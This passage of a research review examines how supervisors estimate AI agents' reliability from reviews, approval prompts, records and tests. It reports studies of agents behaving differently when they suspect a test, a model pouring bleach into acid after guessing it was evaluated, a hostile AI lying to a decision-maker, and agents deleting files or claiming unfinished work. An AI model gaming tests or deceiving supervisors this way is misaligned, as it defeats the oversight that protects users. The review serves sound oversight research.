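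One study used 414 multiple-choice questions from an international mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly in August 2023, compared with 67% for people recruited online, but it did no better on questions that people found easy than on those they found hard. The 911 participants who forecast ChatGPT's answers still expected it to do worse on harder questions, though their forecasts fell with difficulty only half as steeply as forecasts about a human did. A failure on an easy question also lowered their expectations more than a failure on a hard one, even though it was no stronger evidence of poor performance for this model.

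Experience didn't fully correct the error. In a second experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a question to a human or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans were right on 78% of easy questions and 23% of hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard questions. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of people ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Seeing the AI succeed where humans fail had apparently persuaded some people that it was also better at easy questions.

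Bizarre errors can have the opposite effect, making people undervalue an agent. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. In their hypothetical example of how such answers differ, a parent asks which car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat doesn't help, but advice on baby food is much stranger. Among people who saw the more reasonable kind of error, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger kind. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, and most of its answers were highly useful.

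People don't generalise from every answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements in which someone saw a model's answer to one question and could then revise their forecast for another. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody's forecast changed. A program trained on the judgements predicted a changed forecast 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, it predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would change forecasts about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television comedy wouldn't change forecasts about arithmetic.

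Generalisations that seemed sensible often failed. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out an economics figure and then got a basic sum wrong. Vafa and colleagues also found that when errors were very serious, people's predicted beliefs matched the performance of larger models slightly less well than that of smaller ones, because the larger models induced false confidence. The scores at the highest stakes ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and all the models are now old, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

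Generalising across tasks is justified when the tasks depend on the same part of the agent. A robot with a worn gripper will drop cups as well as bottles. Generalising misleads when the supervisor assumes a single general ability, and people seem reluctant to give up that assumption. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence otherwise. A supervisor who has watched a coding agent solve a difficult algorithm may stop checking how it handles files because that seems trivial by comparison. The agent's own record is a better guide if it is long enough to show whether failures on one kind of task tend to occur alongside failures on the other.

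### From one agent to its neighbours

One agent's failure can also change a supervisor's opinion of the others. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) illustrates this with a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails. The driver's trust is component-specific if they lose trust only in the cruise control, and system-wide if they also lose trust in the car's other automated systems.

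The two-gauge experiment by Keller and Rice supports the system-wide account, since participants seemed to judge both automated aids by one overall value. If one aid is always right and the other is right 70% of the time, someone who treats both as 85% reliable will check the first too often and the second too seldom.

Whether one agent's failure should make a supervisor suspect the others depends on what the agents share. Suppose again that a fleet of robots runs the same software. There is a 5% chance of a software fault, which would affect every robot, and each robot has a separate 5% chance of a hardware fault. A robot with either fault or both fails 10% of its tasks, and a sound one fails 2%. When one robot fails a task, the probability that it is faulty rises from about 10% to 35%, and the probability that any other given robot is faulty rises to 22%. If the robots shared nothing, the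 probability for the others would stay at about 10%.

The pattern of failures across the fleet helps to locate the fault. Two failures by the same robot raise the probability of a software fault from 5% to 37%, while one failure by each of two robots raises it to 48%.

Copies of one AI model are an extreme case of shared software. If one copy deletes files without permission because of how the developer trained it, the others probably have the same tendency, and a supervisor would be right to distrust them all. But copies can have different instructions, tools and access rights, so if a misleading instruction caused the deletion, the others may be no more dangerous than the supervisor already thought. Product names don't reliably show which agents share a model, since agents from different companies may run on the same model and agents from one company may run on different models. Before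 distrusting the other copies, a supervisor can give one of them the same task and instructions in a setting where a failure does no harm, then change the instructions to see whether the failure goes away.

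## How often do people catch unsafe or defective work by AI agents?

A supervisor can diagnose a failure only after someone has noticed it. Researchers measure how often people notice by planting defects or dangerous actions in an agent's work and counting how many of them reviewers catch. In recent experiments, average catch rates ranged from about one in seven to about two in three, and people were often confident in the faulty work they accepted.

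### Code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 Python programmers six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Before submitting the code, participants could read and edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

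One task was to total each member's charges after refunds and cancellations. The defective code ignored refunds, so a charge followed by an equal refund left a balance instead of zero. Nine of the 12 people who faced this defect fixed it. Another task was to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, and the defective code also merged classes that followed one another without overlapping. Only one person in 12 fixed that defect.

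Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round of three tasks. They then saw how their solutions had performed, and in the second round they resolved 18 of 35 (51%). The improvement remained statistically clear after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks. However, practice may have contributed, and participants also learned from the feedback that some tasks contained traps. One said this was why they checked more thoroughly afterwards. Supervisors at work seldom find out so quickly that results they accepted were defective.

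The samples are small. Even if every task counts as an independent trial, the 95% intervals run from 14% to 45% for the first round and from 34% to 69% for the second. A different choice of defects could also have changed the averages a lot.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 silent defects they left unresolved. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for unresolved ones, and it barely changed after the feedback. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, perhaps because they knew how hard they had looked but not whether it was enough. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved.

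The researchers also traced how far each review got.

| How the review of a silent defect ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| The person checked further, but only in general terms | 23 |
| The person tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| The person produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
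| The person fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 unsuccessful reviews, the participant never tested a specific risk. General checks typically involved rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Participants did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but in the second round more of those checks could expose the defect, and participants interpreted the results better. Counting checks would not have shown this improvement.

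Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged use of AI weakens the skills people need for oversight. These results don't support that claim and are at most weak evidence against it, because the study compared 36 people at one point in time and didn't track changes in their skills.

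### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert for a short time and that a single success can dull their attention again. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 where a task with correct code came in between.

This evidence is thin because the first figure comes from twelve people and the second from six, so one or two careless participants could account for much of the gap. A test that allowed for repeated results from the same people gave a p-value of 0.046, and the researchers call the finding suggestive.

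Fading alertness also can't easily explain why the second figure is only 9%. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so detection should have returned to about that level if the effect of the failure had worn off. Either the intervening success made people less careful than they had been at the start, or the six people in that group happened to do badly. Overall, participants resolved about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure as before one.

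### One dangerous command among many

Participants in that experiment spent several minutes on each task. Someone approving an agent's commands one at a time makes a much narrower decision, and may make it dozens of times in a session. Anthropic tested this kind of approval with 1,053 paid testers before it made its automated check the default in August 2026. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command had no effect.

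The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89.0%). Both caught 137, the check alone caught 800, the testers alone caught 6, and neither caught the remaining 110. Adding a human reviewer to the automated check would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

With so many testers, chance could have shifted the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. A more serious concern is that the testers may not have behaved like real users. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own code, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which might have made them more careful. And Anthropic was presenting evidence for a change to its own product. The gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it, but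 the catch rate could be considerably higher among developers protecting their own work.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit is a plausible cause, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the late group may have contained more testers who were careless from the start. An experiment would have to place the dangerous command at random in sessions with the same number of prompts to separate these explanations. Anthropic doesn't say whether it did this.

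Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and a model graded the harm.

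### Why people reject plans but approve commands

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. The 3% doesn't measure how many dangerous commands people catch, because most commands are probably harmless.

The contrast does suggest that people engage with plans in a way they don't with commands, perhaps partly because plans show them more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes give much more information. Even a careful reader may learn little from the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains.

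The same paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). These reports can't be used to estimate how often review fails, because people seldom report the accidents they prevented.

Many people also don't try to read the prompts. Only 3 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. The growth of auto-approval among experienced users therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they trust the agent more.

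### The shortcuts developers take

Experienced developers say that they review code more closely than commands, but they too look for ways to save effort. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents for their work, 12 of them at one large technology company. Most of them rarely watched an agent while it worked. They usually gave it small tasks and reviewed the result, using four shortcuts:

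- **Judging the plan instead of the work.** Some developers read the agent's plan closely and assumed that the agent had followed it. This may help to explain why users reject so many plans. But a sound plan is no protection against an agent that departs from it or carries out one step badly.
- **Treating passed tests as proof.** Reading test results is much faster than reading code, and several developers acknowledged that the method is only as good as the tests. The silent defects in the Python experiment would have defeated it by design.
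- **Skimming.** Developers glanced over function names, summaries of changes or the agent's explanations for anything that looked wrong. This can reveal a missing file or a needless function. It is less likely to reveal a refund that the code ignores.
- **Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory.** One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month before. He had read every line and thought the code looked legitimate.

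The last shortcut weakens review most in areas the reviewer knows little about, which fits the low success rate of beginners in the Python experiment. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. This is reasonable if the agents' errors are independent, but two agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake.

Developers reviewed agents' work more carefully when more was at stake. One said he read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on, whereas another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reading everything takes a lot of effort, partly because agents write so much code and partly because the reviewer did not write it. When an agent fixes one fault, it may also change something else, so the developer may have to read the whole result again.

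The interviews show what developers say they do, but can't measure how many defects each shortcut lets through. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related skill in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false, so developers can use one to check whether a program does what they want. The researchers showed 86 programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. Participants accepted 74% of the sound assertions but recognised only 49% of the faulty ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

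These programmers rejected 49% of the defective assertions but only 26% of the sound ones, so their judgements were somewhat better than chance. Adding a plain-language explanation didn't improve accuracy overall. Poor explanations reduced accuracy compared with good ones, and they made people more confident than they were with no explanation.

### Watching an agent use the web

Web agents create a different oversight problem because the website itself may be designed to mislead whoever is using it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share personal data or a false claim that stock was running out. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and oversaw eight others by watching recordings of OpenAI's web agent, Operator. They could pause the recording or skip a task if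 they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

People avoided the manipulation in 85% of cases on average when overseeing the agent, compared with 72% when working alone. They avoided it more often with the agent on ten of the designs, equally often on four and less often on two. Each figure for a single design comes from only about ten to twelve people, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

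Much of this success is probably due to Operator. In an earlier test without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People overseeing it avoided the manipulation about 98% of the time on those 11 designs, but only 54% of the time on the five that needed a human decision. People working alone avoided it 33% of the time on those five.

Overseers also avoided some traps without recognising them. Many stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This habit helps only when the agent behaves oddly. People reported noticing a manipulative design slightly less often when overseeing than when working alone, and several said they had looked only at the product or page the agent had chosen. One participant accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then decided on a second look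 that they might be too small.

People may behave differently with a live agent than they do in recorded tasks. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising web agents in a study of 48 people on live websites. The type of supervision affected how often people faced a problematic action more reliably than it affected whether they corrected one once it was visible. Strategies based on approving a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions, but without an equally strong improvement in people's ability to stop those that occurred.

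People also miss ordinary mistakes in a web agent's answers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies. In the first, 12 people asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

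The second study tested three ways of summarising the agent's work. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart emphasises the process.

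The third study combined the list with the agent's full record in a new interface. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with this interface, the same number as with the standard one. But for the 11 they accepted, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, up from 3.6 with the standard one. The list showed the agent's own claims, so a requirement could have a green tick even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting it.

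### What a clean review is worth

When a reviewer approves something, how much safer should a supervisor consider it? Let $d$ be the detection rate and $f$ the share of sound work that the reviewer wrongly rejects. By Bayes' rule, a clean review changes the odds of a hidden hazard as follows:

$$\text{odds after a clean review} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

If the reviewer raises no false alarms, the multiplier is one minus the detection rate. The table applies the formula to work with a 10% chance of containing a hazard.

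| Reviewer and work | Hazards caught | Sound work rejected | Multiplier | 10% chance of a hazard becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, dangerous commands | 13.6% | Taken as 0 | 0.86 | 8.8% |
| Automated check, same commands | 89% | Taken as 0 | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Programmers, silent defects, first round | 28% | Taken as 0 | 0.72 | 7.4% |
| Programmers, silent defects, second round | 51% | Taken as 0 | 0.49 | 5.1% |
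| Programmers, assertions | 49% | 26% | 0.69 | 7.1% |
| Reviewers of web answers, standard interface | 54% | 8% | 0.50 | 5.3% |

The rows marked "taken as 0" show the strongest evidence a clean review could provide at the given detection rate. A tester who refused 13.6% of all commands at random would also catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, but the multiplier would be 1 and approval would give no evidence that a command was safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands its testers refused. If they refused 3%, like ordinary users, the multiplier would be 0.89 instead of 0.86. The automated check's multiplier of 0.11 also depends on its false alarms.

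False alarms also weaken the evidence from a rejection. If one of the programmers tested by Kaufman and colleagues rejects an assertion, the odds that it is faulty rise by a factor of only 1.9 (0.49/0.26). An assertion that had a 10% chance of being faulty would then have a 17% chance.

About 15 clean reviews by independent testers would lower the odds of a defect as much as one clean result from the automated check. Even 15 might not be enough, because people tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of all defects resemble the refund error, which 75% of reviewers catch, and half resemble the timetable error, which 8% catch. One reviewer misses 58.5% of the defects on average. If every defect were equally hard to find, two independent reviewers would both miss 34%, but with this mixture they both miss 45%. Of the defects the first reviewer misses, 79% resemble the timetable error, so a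 second reviewer would do better to look for a different kind of fault than to repeat the first review.

The same adjustment applies to a long clean record. By the rule of three, 300 tasks without a failure put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 1%, provided that reviewers would have noticed every failure. If they notice only a share $d$ of failures, the limit after $n$ tasks without a noticed failure is about $3/(nd)$. At a detection rate of 13.6%, the limit after 300 such tasks is about 7.4%, and a supervisor would need about 2,200 to lower it to 1%.

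## When does an agent's record mislead?

When reviewers miss defects, an agent's record omits those failures. Even an accurate record can mislead, because it covers only the work that the supervisor gave the agent, let it finish, and observed.

### Agents dropped too soon

Suppose a supervisor gives each new agent five trial runs and drops any agent that fails two or more. If every agent has a true failure rate of 10%, about 8% of them will be dropped through bad luck. Their recorded failure rates are at least 40% and stay there because they get no more work. The agents that pass have been slightly lucky, so their recorded rate averages 7% after the trial, but further work brings it to 9.9% by 100 runs. The average recorded rate over all the agents, including those the supervisor dropped, is then 12.5%, which is higher than the true 10%.

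People who avoid an option after bad results miss later results that could correct their low opinion of it. Researchers call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Denrell and March and shows that the bias remains even if people use a distrusted option less instead of avoiding it entirely. In one example, a learner takes two observations of something whose true average is zero, then takes ten more if their average is above zero but only one more if it isn't. A first average of +1 falls to about +0.17 on average, while a first average of −1 rises only to about −0.67. About 59% of learners end up with an average below the true one.

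Bayes' rule offers some protection against a misleading record. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners are right on average, although most of them end up slightly too pessimistic. If a supervisor knows that similar agents fail about 10% of the time and gives that experience the weight of 20 tasks, two failures in five runs raise the estimated failure rate to only 16%.

A second trial can also correct the error. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 agents fail 10% of the time and the other 100 fail 40% of the time. The five-run trial rejects about 73 of the better agents and 66 of the worse ones, so more than half of the rejected agents are from the better group. If the supervisor gives the rejected agents another 20 harmless tasks and takes back those with four failures or fewer, about 70 of the 73 better agents return, but only three of the 66 worse ones do.

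The hot-stove effect assumes that people see how an agent performs whenever they use it. If failures stay hidden until someone inspects the work, and supervisors mostly inspect agents they distrust, the bias reverses. Extra checks can correct a bad first impression, but supervisors rarely make the checks that would correct a good one, so they overrate agents on average. In Denrell's example, taking ten more observations after a bad start and one after a good start makes the final average too high by as much as the hot-stove effect made it too low. Supervisors therefore also need to check a random sample of their trusted agents' work.

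### Failures that someone prevented

A supervisor who stops an agent in time prevents a failure and also keeps it out of the record. Self-driving cars are the best-known example. Under rules dating from 2014, California required companies testing these cars to report each year how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern. The latest reports cover more than 9 million miles, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

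The number of takeovers depends on the driver as well as the car, since a nervous driver will take over more often than a relaxed one. The department warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. They also leave out simulations, tests in other states and services that run under a deployment permit. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, still cited a rise in takeovers from 103 in 2024 to 244 in 2025 as a reason to doubt a planned robotaxi that uses Nuro's technology. The software may have become worse, but the company may also have driven more miles, moved to busier streets or told its drivers to be more careful.

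Counting only crashes has the opposite problem. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, examined 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, nearly all of them with a trained operator at the wheel. The cars had 18 contacts with other vehicles or people, some of them trivial. To estimate how many more the operators had prevented, the researchers simulated what would have happened after each takeover:

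1. They started from the car's position and speed at the moment of the takeover and used the same version of the software to calculate what the car would have done next.
2. If its simulated path overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, they used a model of human reactions to estimate whether that person would have braked or swerved in time.
3. If the two would still have touched, they counted a simulated contact and estimated how severe it would have been.

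The simulations added 29 contacts to the 18 real ones, which made up only 38% of the total. Five of the eight most serious contacts, in which an airbag deployed or probably would have, were simulated. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, which implies over 29,000 takeovers, or more than 600 for every real or simulated contact. Neither the takeovers nor the real contacts alone would have given a good estimate of how the cars would perform without an operator.

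Waymo's simulations used the company's own models, which predicted a single reaction in each situation, although real drivers' reactions vary. Schwall and colleagues call such results informative but not definitive.

California has now dropped the takeover reports because they did not provide "meaningful safety insights", according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies must instead report takeovers made in response to a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. This excludes routine and precautionary takeovers, but someone still has to judge which ones count. Another measure the department proposed, a count of hard braking, depends less on judgement. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour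 or more.

Users of coding agents can make a similar correction. Suppose an agent would cause damage in 50 of 1,000 tasks (5%) without supervision. Its user stops it in 40 of those, and also interrupts 95 of the 950 tasks that would have gone well. The record then contains 10 failures (1%) and 135 interruptions (13.5%). If the user reruns a random sample of the interrupted tasks on an isolated copy of the project, about 30% will end in damage. This suggests that the 135 interruptions prevented about 40 failures, and adding the 10 recorded failures gives about 50. The 1% failure rate depends on the user's supervision, so it is not a reason to stop supervising.

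### Harder work for trusted agents

Supervisors tend to give harder tasks to agents that have done well. Suppose an agent fails 2% of easy tasks and 12% of hard ones. If one task in ten is hard, it fails 3% of the time. If the supervisor is impressed and assigns hard tasks six times in ten, the agent fails 8% of the time. A CUSUM test with a 3% baseline failure rate would probably signal a decline, although the agent has not changed.

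The same practice can make a worse agent look better.

| Agent | Share of tasks that are hard | Failures on easy tasks | Failures on hard tasks | Failures overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 60% | 2% | 12% | 8% |
| Distrusted | 5% | 4% | 20% | 4.8% |

The distrusted agent is worse at both easy and hard tasks, but it has fewer failures overall because it does almost no hard ones. To correct for this, the supervisor can apply each agent's failure rates on easy and hard tasks to the same mix of work. With equal numbers of each, the trusted agent would fail 7% of the time and the distrusted one 12%. Crash-rate comparisons need the same adjustment when fleets drive on different roads.

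This correction requires enough tasks of each kind. If the distrusted agent has done 200 tasks, only ten were hard. Two failures in ten are compatible with any true failure rate from about 3% to 56%, so the supervisor can't yet tell which agent is better at hard work. Periodically giving every agent the same small set of reference tasks would help. The supervisor should also classify tasks by difficulty before seeing the results, since they might otherwise call a task hard because the agent failed it. Results from other agents are a better basis for this classification than people's sense of difficulty, which may be a poor guide, as it was for ChatGPT's mathematics answers.

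More capable agents may also face problems unlike any in their earlier work. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give the example of high-stakes automated negotiations, which a person might never have entered. They argue that a supervisor should compare the problems the agent would meet with those the supervisor would meet alone. In their model, delegating one type of problem can be reasonable even if the agent's goals differ somewhat from the supervisor's, but delegating every type requires almost perfect agreement. A good record on customer refunds is therefore a much stronger reason to let an agent handle more refunds than to let it negotiate contracts.

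### Good behaviour during tests

An agent may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and temporarily reduced the car's emissions. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) warns that tests of advanced AI could fail in the same way. Such deception can arise without anyone designing it. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, researchers tried to prevent simulated organisms from replicating quickly by checking their replication rates in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others.

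A supervisor can tell a good agent from a bad one by its record only if the two would probably have produced different records. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with a coding assistant that was equally likely to be good or bad before it passed 1,000 tests. A good assistant always writes secure code, so the likelihood ratio of bad to good is the bad assistant's chance of passing every test.

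| What the bad assistant does | Chance that it passes all 1,000 tests | Probability that the assistant is bad after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code in 1% of tasks, including tests | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Cannot recognise tests, and misbehaves at the rate that suits it best | 37% | 27% |
| Recognises every test and behaves well in it | 100% | 50% |

In the last case the likelihood ratio is exactly one, so no number of tests would change the supervisor's opinion. A bad assistant that recognised most but not all tests would have a ratio somewhat below one.

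The middle case is more encouraging than it looks from the 37% chance of passing. An assistant that misbehaves often will probably fail a test and never reach real users, so with 1,000 tests, its best rate for getting insecure code to users is about one task in 1,000. If it passes, it will write insecure code in about 10 of its next 10,000 jobs. With 10,000 tests, its chance of passing would still be about 37%, but its best rate would fall to one task in 10,000. Extra tests would therefore make the assistant misbehave less often without making it easier to catch. The calculation assumes that testers notice every piece of insecure code, but human reviewers miss some.

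### Hiding the hazard among routine tasks

An agent's record can mislead if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks in which something in the scene makes a harmless-sounding instruction dangerous. In one task, an operator asks a robot to put anything that needs to stay cold in the fridge, but one item is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is only for reagents. In early versions, models that met the hazard immediately often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two routine tasks before each hazardous one.

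Where Alt could read the models' reasoning, the reasoning suggested that they still suspected a test in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of episodes in which they controlled a robot step by step. Most of these cases involved DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it seemed to suspect a test and 39% when it didn't.

Much of that gap probably arose because DeepSeek suspected tests most often in chat, where it was rarely unsafe. Alt's figures imply that the two rates would still have been about 28% and 37% if suspicion had made no difference within any setting. Suspicion also didn't always lead to caution. In one episode, DeepSeek reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation, guessed that it was expected to obey, and poured bleach into acid.

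The setting mattered much more. DeepSeek acted unsafely in 2% of episodes when it only had to say what an imagined robot should do, and in 80% when it controlled a simulated robot arm, although it had the same information about the hazard. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely much more often when controlling the arm, while the three closed models showed no measurable increase. For some models, then, a safe record in chat is very weak evidence that they will control a robot safely, even if they are not disguising anything.

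Incomplete logs make such behaviour harder to investigate, and two of Alt's six models seldom returned any reasoning. More generally, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Limiting what a disguised agent can do

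A supervisor who can't tell from the record whether an agent is good or bad can still limit the harm a bad one could do. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask how much information to give an AI that is either a perfect ally or a complete enemy.

In one model, a decision-maker chooses which patients receive a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The decision-maker knows from historical data what share of patients need treatment. They can also give the AI further facts about each patient, such as the pattern of their irregular heartbeats, and ask how these relate to the need for treatment. The AI knows the answer and may lie, but only in ways that fit the historical data, so the decision-maker can't detect the lie.

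Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and one of these facts divides patients into a group of 40% and a group of 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. A friendly AI reveals this, for a gain of 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI could claim that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the claim fits the overall rate. The decision-maker then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

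Fudenberg and Liang's main result is that the decision-maker should reveal only facts that pick out rare groups whose need may be high, and leave everyone else in one large group. In this example, a fact that picks out just under 20% of patients limits the possible gain and loss to about 0.2 each. The AI can't get the remaining patients treated, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which would be more than 40% of all patients.

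The right choice depends on how likely the AI is to be hostile. The formulas imply that the decision-maker in this example should reveal the more informative fact if the probability is below one-third, only the rarer fact if it is between one-third and one-half, and nothing if it is above one-half. When fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, revealing only the rarer fact has no advantage on average, though it still suits someone who wants to cap the possible harm.

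The model covers a single decision, so the decision-maker never learns from how the patients fare. With repeated decisions, the decision-maker would soon catch the hostile AI's lie. If two-thirds of the larger group really needed treatment, the chance that none of the first five patients treated needed it would be 0.4%. But a hostile AI that expected many decisions might give honest advice at first to build a good record. Fudenberg and Liang leave repeated decisions to future work.

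### Unannounced checks

Observation regains some of its value if the agent can't tell when it is being watched. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a supervisor who hides from an AI whether its task is real or a test. If the supervisor commits to a testing plan in advance, they can catch a bad AI during tests and make it behave better on real tasks. With enough tests, the supervisor can bring either effect as close to perfect as they want. Tests can still catch a bad AI without this commitment, or if the AI gets some clues about which tasks are real.

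Realistic tests are hard to build, as Alt found. Supervisors can avoid this problem by reviewing a random sample of real jobs, chosen only after the agent has finished. They should examine the work itself, since agents sometimes claim to have done things they haven't. The sample should also cover every setting in which the agent works. DeepSeek answered safely in chat, so a sample of chats alone would have missed its unsafe behaviour with the robot arm.

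Suppose a bad agent misbehaves in 1% of jobs, a good one never does, and reviewers catch the misbehavior in half of the bad jobs they review. If they review 500 random jobs, they have only an 8% chance of finding nothing wrong with the bad agent's work. A clean result would lower the probability that an agent is bad from 50% to about 8%. If the bad agent misbehaves in only one job in 1,000, the same clean result would lower the probability only to 44%, and the reviewers would need 5,000 jobs for equally strong evidence.

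## What makes supervisors' estimates more accurate?

Random reviews of finished jobs help a supervisor judge an agent, but they take time and happen after any harm is done. Supervisors can also use better figures about their monitors, better alarms, and tests of what caused a failure. In experiments, some of these remedies save time without catching more hazards, and others work only for certain kinds of failure.

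### Which reliability figure to show

Several accurate statistics can describe the same detector, and people use some of them better than others. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared three kinds of statistic in an experiment with 60 students. As in Guo and Yang's study of trust, the students steered simulated drones while a detector warned them of threats in the drones' photographs, which they could check on a second screen. Each student did 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a stronger one, and threats were present in 30% of trials.

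One group knew what share of the detector's answers were right. A second group knew its predictive values, meaning how often its alarms and its silences were correct. The third knew what share of threats it detected and how often it stayed silent when there was no threat. The table shows how often each group accepted the detector's silence without checking the photographs, and each group's average score per trial out of 15.

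| Figures shown (weaker detector; stronger detector) | Silences accepted, weaker | Silences accepted, stronger | Score, weaker | Score, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
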